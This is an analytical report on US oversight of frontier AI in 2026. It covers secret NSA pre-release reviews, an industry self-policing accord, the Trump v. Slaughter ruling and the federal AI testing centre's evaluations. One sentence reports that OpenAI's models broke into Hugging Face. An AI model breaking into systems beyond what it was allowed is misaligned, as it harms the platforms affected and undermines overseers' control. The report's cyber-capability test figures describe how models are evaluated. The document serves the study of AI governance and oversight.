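The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so reviewing it beforehand seems especially valuable. But the US government cannot make foreign developers wait, and reviewing only American open models might cause American developers to fall behind.

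The administration has still not published the framework. Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that it remained secret. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration was still keeping the reviews secret. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check the claim or judge the reasons. In August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

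### How a voluntary scheme can bind

A company may join a voluntary scheme because it fears a shutdown if it refuses, even if the risk is fairly small. The phased release delayed GPT-5.6's public launch by thirteen days, and Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for about nineteen. If a day of delay and a day of shutdown did a company equal harm, fear alone would justify waiting only if refusal carried more than a 68 per cent chance of a similar shutdown (13 ÷ 19). But a shutdown does more harm per day, because customers have already built the model into their work. If it does five times as much, a chance above 14 per cent is enough (13 ÷ 95). The factor of five is only an illustration, but a company could put the risk that high without an explicit threat from officials.

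A developer also expects to return with another model in a few months and meet the same officials. In the meantime it may want a government contract, an export licence or quick help after a cyberattack. If it refuses a request, it could lose goodwill in all of these dealings, even if nobody mentions them. The relationship restrains officials too. Companies have been showing the government their models early, and they could show less or show it later if officials delayed releases for no good reason.

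A developer's willingness to cooperate also depends on what its rivals do. If every leading developer waits 30 days, none falls behind the others, so each gives up less by cooperating. A company that refuses will stand out, especially if the others advertise that their models have passed the government's review, which De Mooy thinks the process allows. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days. The pressure to cooperate weakens when strong competitors are outside the scheme, as developers of open models are.

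### Is it licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have very different views of regulation, but both argue that the administration has created a licensing system in all but name. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that the secret framework, the export controls on Anthropic and the approval of GPT-5.6, none of which created a licence on its own, together let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Congress never explicitly granted that power.

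Conner is especially worried about abuse. He imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while allowing the release of a rival's model in which the president's family has invested. He reports no evidence that either has happened. He also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

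In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño (2026) of Cato opposes requiring approval for AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs, but he thinks the current arrangement, which he calls "a licensing system in disguise", might be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a process that Congress set up and oversees. In the AI reviews, he argues, nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and a company has almost nothing to dispute because the process is so informal.

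Anthropic had let government researchers test its safeguards before the export controls, so Londoño goes too far when he says the Fable episode showed that companies that skip the tests will likely face retaliation. There is no public case of a developer suffering for refusing a review. But Anthropic's experience is not very reassuring, since cooperating with the testers did not protect it.

In law, a licence is a permission without which an activity is illegal. OpenAI could have legally released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, so the critics' claim about licensing can only concern how the review works in practice. The customer-by-customer approval is good evidence for that claim. The rejected models would be better evidence if someone confirmed that their developers had wanted to release them and felt unable to.

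The administration's defenders can reply that a company may lawfully talk to its government and take its advice. The White House has said it does not conduct oversight of AI models because such "overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Victoria Espinel, head of the trade group Business Software Alliance, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach" (TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026)). OpenAI's conduct gives this reply some support. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models. OpenAI probably had its own reasons to do so, since no developer wants its product to be behind a major cyberattack.

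Defenders also argue that informal cooperation is fast and that publishing the tests would help attackers. A recent episode involving encryption supports both points. According to VandeHei, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. In early December the NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption. A law or regulation would have taken far longer, and hostile codebreakers would have learned where to look from a public rule listing the mathematics to avoid.

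The request went beyond the June order, which covers access to models before release and gives officials no say over what companies research. An informal process can expand in this way without outsiders having a chance to object. VandeHei praises the request as "smart, proactive thinking", and it may well have been, but it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

### De Mooy's five questions

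De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She judges whether the review is a proper process or just a way for officials to keep their discretion by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions. The table gives the answers available to outsiders and summarises what she would want instead.

| Question | What outsiders know | What a sound process would need |
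|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA's director decides, using secret cyber tests | Public categories of capability and a public standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days, with no rule on extensions or expiry | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations, chosen by unpublished criteria | Published criteria |
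| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order creates no enforceable rights | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Only what officials and companies choose to disclose | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions |

Her best argument concerns the first question. For decades, export-control rules have contained public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key in bits or the performance of a computer chip. A manufacturer could check its product against the threshold to see whether it had obligations, while the government's methods of assessing the product stayed classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing which kinds of ability trigger a review, such as carrying out certain cyberattacks automatically, and keeping the test problems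 secret. This would address most of the worry about helping attackers. It would be less useful for a danger that nobody had foreseen, like the progress on encryption.

A numerical threshold is harder to choose for AI than for encryption keys. Several laws and bills use training compute, which a developer knows before training starts. De Mooy considers it a useful first screen but a poor measure of danger. A developer can keep a model just under the threshold, better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, and further training that takes little compute can add dangerous skills to a finished model. She would therefore combine the threshold with tests of what a model can do and let officials update both. Developers would still face some uncertainty, but much less than under a "you know what I mean" standard.

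Without a deadline, officials can block a release by delaying it and never have to give reasons. De Mooy would limit officials to five possible results, each with written reasons: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. If the review period ended without a result, the developer could release the model. This default puts the burden of acting on the government, and anyone who fears an irreversible mistake more than a delay could reasonably prefer that the model be held until officials decide. The order doesn't specify which default applies.

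The list of approved organisations has attracted less attention than the tests. A bank that can use a powerful model to fix its software weeks before its competitors gains a commercial advantage as well as better security, and officials help decide which bank gets it. Small companies and academic researchers are less likely to know whom to ask for access. Similarly, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies that have read the framework are large and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. It is also unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner, which matters to allies whose hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

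Even the existing transparency is partial. The framework that companies saw in August had no process for telling the public about incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. De Mooy thinks secrecy should cover specific technical findings but not the fact that a review happened, how long it took or how it ended. That seems reasonable and would place little burden on the government.

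### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the last two words being his administration's new official term for AI, with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is public but gives the government almost no role. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

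Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models, during both training and use, for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

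These commitments are broader than the June review because they also cover chemical and biological risks and models that behave in unintended ways. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under Bovens's definition, executives would be accountable to the board committee if it could punish them, but the accord gives neither Congress nor the public a forum.

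The accord is still better than nothing, since an outside auditor may notice problems that a company's own staff missed or kept quiet about. It could also lead to a law, as the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify" the steps over time (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). But President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023, and three years later Congress had not turned them into a general statute. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

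The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promised outside audits and did not carry them out would risk a case. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic, is another of its leaders. The force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

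On 3 December, members of the force met the signatories to set dates. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

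## Trump v. Slaughter and the independence of agencies

The president can dismiss at will all the officials who made the decisions described so far, including Hegseth, Lutnick and the NSA's director. For ninety years, Congress could instead give such powers to an independent commission whose members the president could not dismiss over a disagreement. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) to end that option for nearly every agency that enforces federal law.

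### How an independent commission worked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition, became the model for independent agencies. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner early only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

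Because the terms were staggered, a new president inherited most of the commission. The limit on party membership guaranteed that someone on the commission could dissent and explain why in public. Neither feature would have mattered much if a president could dismiss every member of the other party on his first day. Still, the president always had some influence over the commission, because he chose its chair from among the members and filled vacancies as they arose.

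In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed the New Deal, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The justices reasoned that the FTC mostly helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by hearing cases. They concluded that it exercised none of the president's power, so Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal without cause. Congress later created dozens of agencies on similar lines, including those for nuclear power, labour relations and consumer product safety.

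### The ruling

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, but the Supreme Court kept her out of office while it considered the case.

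Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and can answer for those subordinates only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the First Congress, which in 1789 debated who could dismiss the heads of the first departments and treated the power as the president's. He also relied on *Myers* (1926), in which the Court struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss a postmaster.

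Roberts then had to show that the FTC exercises executive power. He pointed out that it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court for penalties that have run into billions of dollars. In decisions since 1935, the Court had come to regard all of these powers as executive. Roberts concluded that little was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, and the Court overruled what remained.

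Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Constitution does not mention dismissal, and she argued that the debate of 1789 concerned whether the president had the power at all, not whether Congress could regulate it. *Myers* is also a weaker precedent than the majority needed, because the law in that case gave the Senate a share of the dismissal power, whereas the FTC's statute only limited the president's reasons. Roberts answered that if dismissal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more limit it than it can limit pardons. That conclusion follows only if one already accepts his reading of the executive power.

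Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its effects. Congress gave the commissions power to make rules and judge disputes as well as to enforce the law, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls all of it. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House that escapes one agency's investigation but then faces a new rule from another. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch would rather have judges limit how much power Congress may delegate. That approach could threaten broad grants of power like the one over emerging technologies in the 2018 export-control law, though courts have traditionally tolerated wider delegations in foreign affairs.

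The ruling already matters for AI companies. If the FTC's chairman, Ferguson, refuses a presidential instruction about the commission's investigation of several AI developers, the law no longer protects him from being fired.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices held by five votes to four that the law protecting governors is constitutional and that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). They did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify dismissing her.

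Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, based the exception on history. The First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, and a second bank followed with similar independence. He saw the Federal Reserve as their descendant. Sotomayor, who joined him in Cook's case, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why a lesson the founders drew about money should apply to nothing else. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities, so the exception depends on their votes and those of three justices who reject the general rule.

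The Congressional Research Service infers that the Court may judge other removal protections by whether they have founding-era precedents. The founders did not regulate anything much like a frontier model, so an AI commission would have difficulty qualifying for protection.

### White House review and the reclassified civil servants

Trump had begun to bring the commissions under his control well before the ruling. Since the 1980s, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has reviewed major rules from ordinary departments before they take effect. In February 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended this review to many independent agencies. The order also made the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on the agencies' staff. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions.

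A second change affects career staff, who normally keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands. Civil-service law lets most of them contest a dismissal, but it exempts positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a rule letting the president move career positions into this category, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies had proposed moving about 50,000 positions, some 2 per cent of the federal workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*.

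OPM (2026) defended the rule on grounds of accountability. It argued that supervisors have great difficulty removing poor performers and that some employees obstruct the democratic process by deliberately subverting the president's directives. The jobs remain career jobs, which agencies are supposed to fill without regard to party, but employees in them lose their right to appeal. Their own agencies, rather than an outside watchdog, the Office of Special Counsel, will enforce their protection against retaliation for whistleblowing. A scientist who accuses her managers of hiding a test result would therefore have to rely on her own agency for protection.

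The first transfer was much smaller than the proposal. On 3 June Trump moved about 8,000 employees, according to OPM's director, Scott Kupor. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's appendix, nearly all of them senior. Several people can hold the same position. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was among the five departments with the most listed positions. Many of the jobs involve budgets, hiring and procurement, but the list also includes epidemiologists and other scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also includes career staff at independent boards and commissions, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*. Bednar suspects that the administration began with managers because they fit the statute best, and that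 it will add others if it wins in court.

Unions and advocacy groups have filed several lawsuits. In one, the *Amended Complaint* (2026), published by Protect Democracy, contends that the president is stripping non-political employees of protections that Congress required. The main dispute is whether the exemption covers only political appointees or also career staff whose work influences policy. The plaintiffs can also argue that the government took away employees' job security, a form of property, without a hearing. Challenging the procedure is harder because the president makes the transfers himself and the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to him. OPM makes this point in the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*.

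The administration has also dismissed some career employees by citing the president's constitutional power directly, without using the new category. *Slaughter* did not settle whether that is lawful. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and that it mentioned no exception for civil-service protections, though older precedents support them. Lower courts have been sceptical of the dismissals. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, reports that Judge Jesse Furman held in October that such firings violate both the civil-service law and the separation of powers. Wagner also reports that in early December a judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's challenge to go ahead.

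### The argument for presidential control

Roberts's argument about democracy does not depend on the history of 1789, and it would interest someone designing a government from scratch. It runs as follows:

1. Anyone who uses government power should answer to someone the voters chose.
2. Commissioners use government power, because they write binding rules and penalise companies.
3. Voters choose one person to carry out the laws, the president.
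4. The president can answer for an official's conduct only if he can dismiss the official over it.
5. So a commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss answers to nobody the voters chose, and voters cannot tell whom to blame for the commission's mistakes.

This argument is most persuasive when an agency has to weigh one value against another. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research and also make cyberattacks easier. Technical knowledge helps estimate both effects, but it does not determine how much added risk of cyberattacks a country should accept for faster medical research.

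The best objection is that voters choose Congress too. Congress wrote the protections into law and presidents signed them, so a protected commissioner carries out a decision that elected officials made. She also answers to committees that control her budget and to courts that can reverse her. The president had influence as well, since he could choose the chair and dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties. Voters have only loose control over a president, because they judge everything he does with one vote every four years and cannot vote again on a president in his second term.

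Defenders of presidential control can fairly reply that Congress can write the laws but cannot run the agency. That means if a commission makes bad but lawful decisions, no elected person can replace its members until their terms run out.

### The argument for insulation

The opposing argument also ends in accountability, by another route:

1. Congress, which voters elect, decided by law that certain officials should work at some distance from the president.
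2. Some of these officials establish facts that a president may not want known, such as the side effects of a drug or a model's skill at hacking.
3. An official who can lose her job for any reason has a motive to soften such facts or keep quiet about them.
4. Congress, the courts and the voters need the facts to judge the president's own decisions.
5. So protecting the official can make the president more accountable.

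In 1935 the justices relied on something like the third step when they wrote that a person who holds office at another's pleasure cannot be expected to stay independent of him. Stability is another argument for independence, since in the delegation model an agency that swung with elections did worse than one with a steady bias.

However, protection from dismissal removes only one source of pressure on officials. Roberts quoted an article Kagan wrote as a professor, which observed that shielding officials from the president tends to strengthen Congress's hold over them. Gorsuch noted that Humphrey owed his post to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties with lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. A few companies employ many of the leading AI experts, so the prospect of a job at one of them might still influence a regulator whom the president cannot dismiss. Supporters of this protection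 can answer that several competing pressures are less dangerous than one person with the power to dismiss everybody.

The argument also applies better to findings than to decisions. An official may well need job security to report that a model can write working cyberattacks, but it is much less obvious that she needs it to decide whether the public should accept the risk.

### Evidence on whether independence matters

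Most of the evidence on independence comes from central banks. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, scored the independence of central banks in 16 industrial countries and compared it with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3 per cent a year. New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom of the scale, averaged about 8 per cent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation appeared to do little economic harm.

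Sixteen countries are a small sample, and something else may explain both results. The economist Adam Posen argued in 1993 that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and stable prices. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) examined 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* and found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governments replaced the head of the central bank more often. This fits the view that dismissals matter more than the wording of a statute, although an economic crisis could cause both the inflation and the dismissals.

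*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) provides a cleaner test, this one of credibility, by measuring how financial markets moved in the minutes around Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve. The tweets lowered investors' expectations of interest rates by a cumulative tenth of a percentage point or so. Because the window was so short, other news is unlikely to explain the change. Investors apparently thought that even a legally protected central bank would give in slightly to presidential pressure.

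For regulators, the results are more mixed. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) studied telecommunications in the 15 European Union countries from 1997 to 2003. Regulators set the fees that new phone companies paid to use the established company's network. Where the government owned more of the established company, the fees were higher, which favoured that company, but this effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent. Governments may have given independence to regulators they already intended to leave alone, so the study cannot fully separate cause from effect.

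American commissions were less insulated than their statutes suggest. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the work of seven agencies, including the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, through the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political change, and new appointments had more effect than budgets or legislation. Presidents could not fire commissioners at will in those years, so *Slaughter* may change the FTC's ordinary work less than either side expects. It would matter more in the rare case where a president wants the agency to reach a particular finding or pursue a particular target.

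None of this shows how an independent AI regulator would behave. Anyone can check a central bank against published inflation figures, but there is no comparable measure of AI risk, so it would be harder to tell whether independence had improved the regulator's decisions.

### What Congress could still build for AI

Roberts left room for independent bodies that provide information but don't enforce the law. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. Congress could therefore create a body that tests frontier models and reports to its committees, with members whom the president cannot dismiss. The Commerce Department, under the president, would keep any power to restrict a model. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress,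 is already similarly independent of the White House. This arrangement would insulate the findings, for which the argument for independence is strongest, and leave decisions under a president whom voters can hold responsible.

The body would have weaknesses. It probably could not fine a company that refused to hand over a model, because penalising private parties is executive work. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so issuing a test score that automatically triggered legal duties might also count as executive. Much of the government's expertise in testing models' hacking abilities is in the NSA, which the president controls.

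Duties to publish look safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned the general procedural rules Congress sets for agencies. A statute could require an AI regulator to publish its criteria, give written reasons and send test results to Congress within a fixed time. Presidents of both parties have objected to laws that make officials report to Congress without clearing the report first, so the duty to send test results could end up in court. An official whom the president can dismiss can also comply by running a weak test and publishing the result promptly.

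Outside panels are legally secure while they only advise. If a panel's findings bound the agency, its members would probably be exercising executive power, and the president could claim the right to dismiss them. Even advisers are vulnerable in practice. In June 2025 the health secretary dismissed all seventeen members of the committee that advises on vaccines. Congress could set fixed terms for members of an AI panel and let scientific bodies choose them, which would make a similar mass dismissal harder to carry out and easier to challenge.

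The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act, and the president's party holds three seats. The president needs the vote of at least one member of the other party, and if he dismisses both, the commission cannot act until the Senate confirms replacements. This rule would restrain a president who wants to use the commission against a company, but it would help one who wants the commission idle, particularly if developers may release a model whenever the commission has not objected.

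The ruling does not affect federal judges' life tenure. Congress could require officials to persuade a judge before they restrict a model for more than a few days, and the judge could examine secret evidence in private, as the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance already does. Such a rule would have given Anthropic a hearing in June. But it would not help when officials are too lenient, because the president controls whether the government goes to court. It is less clear that Congress could make a special AI tribunal with fixed-term judges independent, because the justices expressly left open whether it can protect the judges of bodies like the Tax Court from removal.

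The president has always been able to dismiss inspectors general at will, and the law only requires him to give Congress thirty days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them without notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. After *Slaughter* the government can argue that even a notice period interferes with the president's power, so Congress should not rely on inspectors general alone to uncover a suppressed test.

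Congress can still give a regulator several years of money at once, or let it charge fees. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve. But long-term funding mainly protects an agency from Congress, and it makes it harder for Congress to use the budget to make officials answer questions. It gives less protection against a president who refuses to spend the money. In September 2025 the Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved.

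Private auditors are not the president's subordinates, so he cannot dismiss them. They can inspect a developer and publish an opinion without raising the problem in *Slaughter*. Making their opinion legally binding raises constitutional doubts, because courts expect a government agency to supervise private bodies that exercise public power. The president now controls that agency, and officials who license auditors could threaten to withdraw their licences.

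State regulators exercise their own state's power, so the ruling does not apply to them. Most states elect their attorney general separately from the governor, a division of executive power that Roberts's reading of the federal Constitution rules out. The president cannot dismiss the officials who enforce a state's AI law, although Congress can preempt the law itself.

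## The US government's AI testing centre

The executive branch set up CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, on its own authority. The administration could therefore also rename the centre, replace its leaders and limit what it published without asking Congress. There is no public evidence that anyone falsified a test result, but officials had several other ways to influence what the public learned.

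### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). In late 2024 the centre published two joint evaluations with its British counterpart, one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

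President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI within hours of returning to office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. After Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the centre's official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

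The centre was renamed, but its work changed less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of models' abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological and chemical weapons, and checks of foreign models for back doors. The centre also helps industry write voluntary standards and has a mandate to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

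Its test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates its method. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about twenty hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so about half the time. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

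The testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do. When customers can reach a model only through its developer, CAISI needs the developer's consent for this and cannot compel it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no company or agency has to act on the centre's findings either. Loesel, an analyst at a free-market think tank, regards this lack of power as an advantage. He argues that an office that can block a release can also demand favours in return for approval, and that a later administration might use that leverage to influence models' output. Voluntary testing avoids this danger, but a company that dislikes its results can stop cooperating.

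### What happened in 2026

In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, but he left four days later. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had asked him to resign after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. Some unnamed officials also linked his departure to the administration's feud with the company. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.

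On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, but the announcement soon disappeared from its website. A Wall Street Journal story, which also ran as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House had ordered the removal. The Journal's unnamed sources also said that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said the administration was "working closely together", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

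The Associated Press was too broad when it later wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In July, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and on 23 July it published its Kimi K3 results. In early December it was asking for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. But NIST had listed no new model assessments since Kimi K3, and the centre had published no report devoted to an American model since the June instruction.

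Fall left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting head since then.

On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd urged the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported a larger role for the NSA, but argued that published results help American researchers and show businesses the risks of Chinese models. In a letter on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the deletion of the agreements and the blocking of the reports. Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but also wrote that Fall had resigned. The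 department has confirmed only that Fall left.

The only evidence for the reporting line to the White House comes from unnamed sources. On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

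Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 8 November 2026). The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Less than two weeks later, DiMolfetta's *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had fired Cairncross. If all these accounts are right, the centre's staff gained two informal superiors and lost one of them within a few weeks, and no published document records either change.

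### How officials can politicise tests without falsifying them

Even if a centre's staff test honestly and never publish a wrong number, officials above them can shape what the public learns, starting with the choice of subjects. If nobody tests a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, no report will show that it can. In September 2025 CAISI reported on censorship as well as security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The stated scope of its GLM-5.2 report was capabilities, security and safeguards. Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda, although publishing them was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI Action Plan. An overseer can spot such a change by comparing each report with earlier ones and with the centre's written instructions. The comparison won't reveal the motive, since a small staff may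 simply have dropped the test it considered least urgent.

The timing of the centre's reports matters because new models quickly replace old ones. An accurate report can still be useless if it comes out after customers have moved on to the next model, and holding a report until after an election can spare officials an awkward debate. The centre published its Kimi K3 results a week after the model's release, so it can work quickly when officials want it to. To detect a political delay, an overseer would need to know when staff finished a draft, when they sent it for approval and when approval came.

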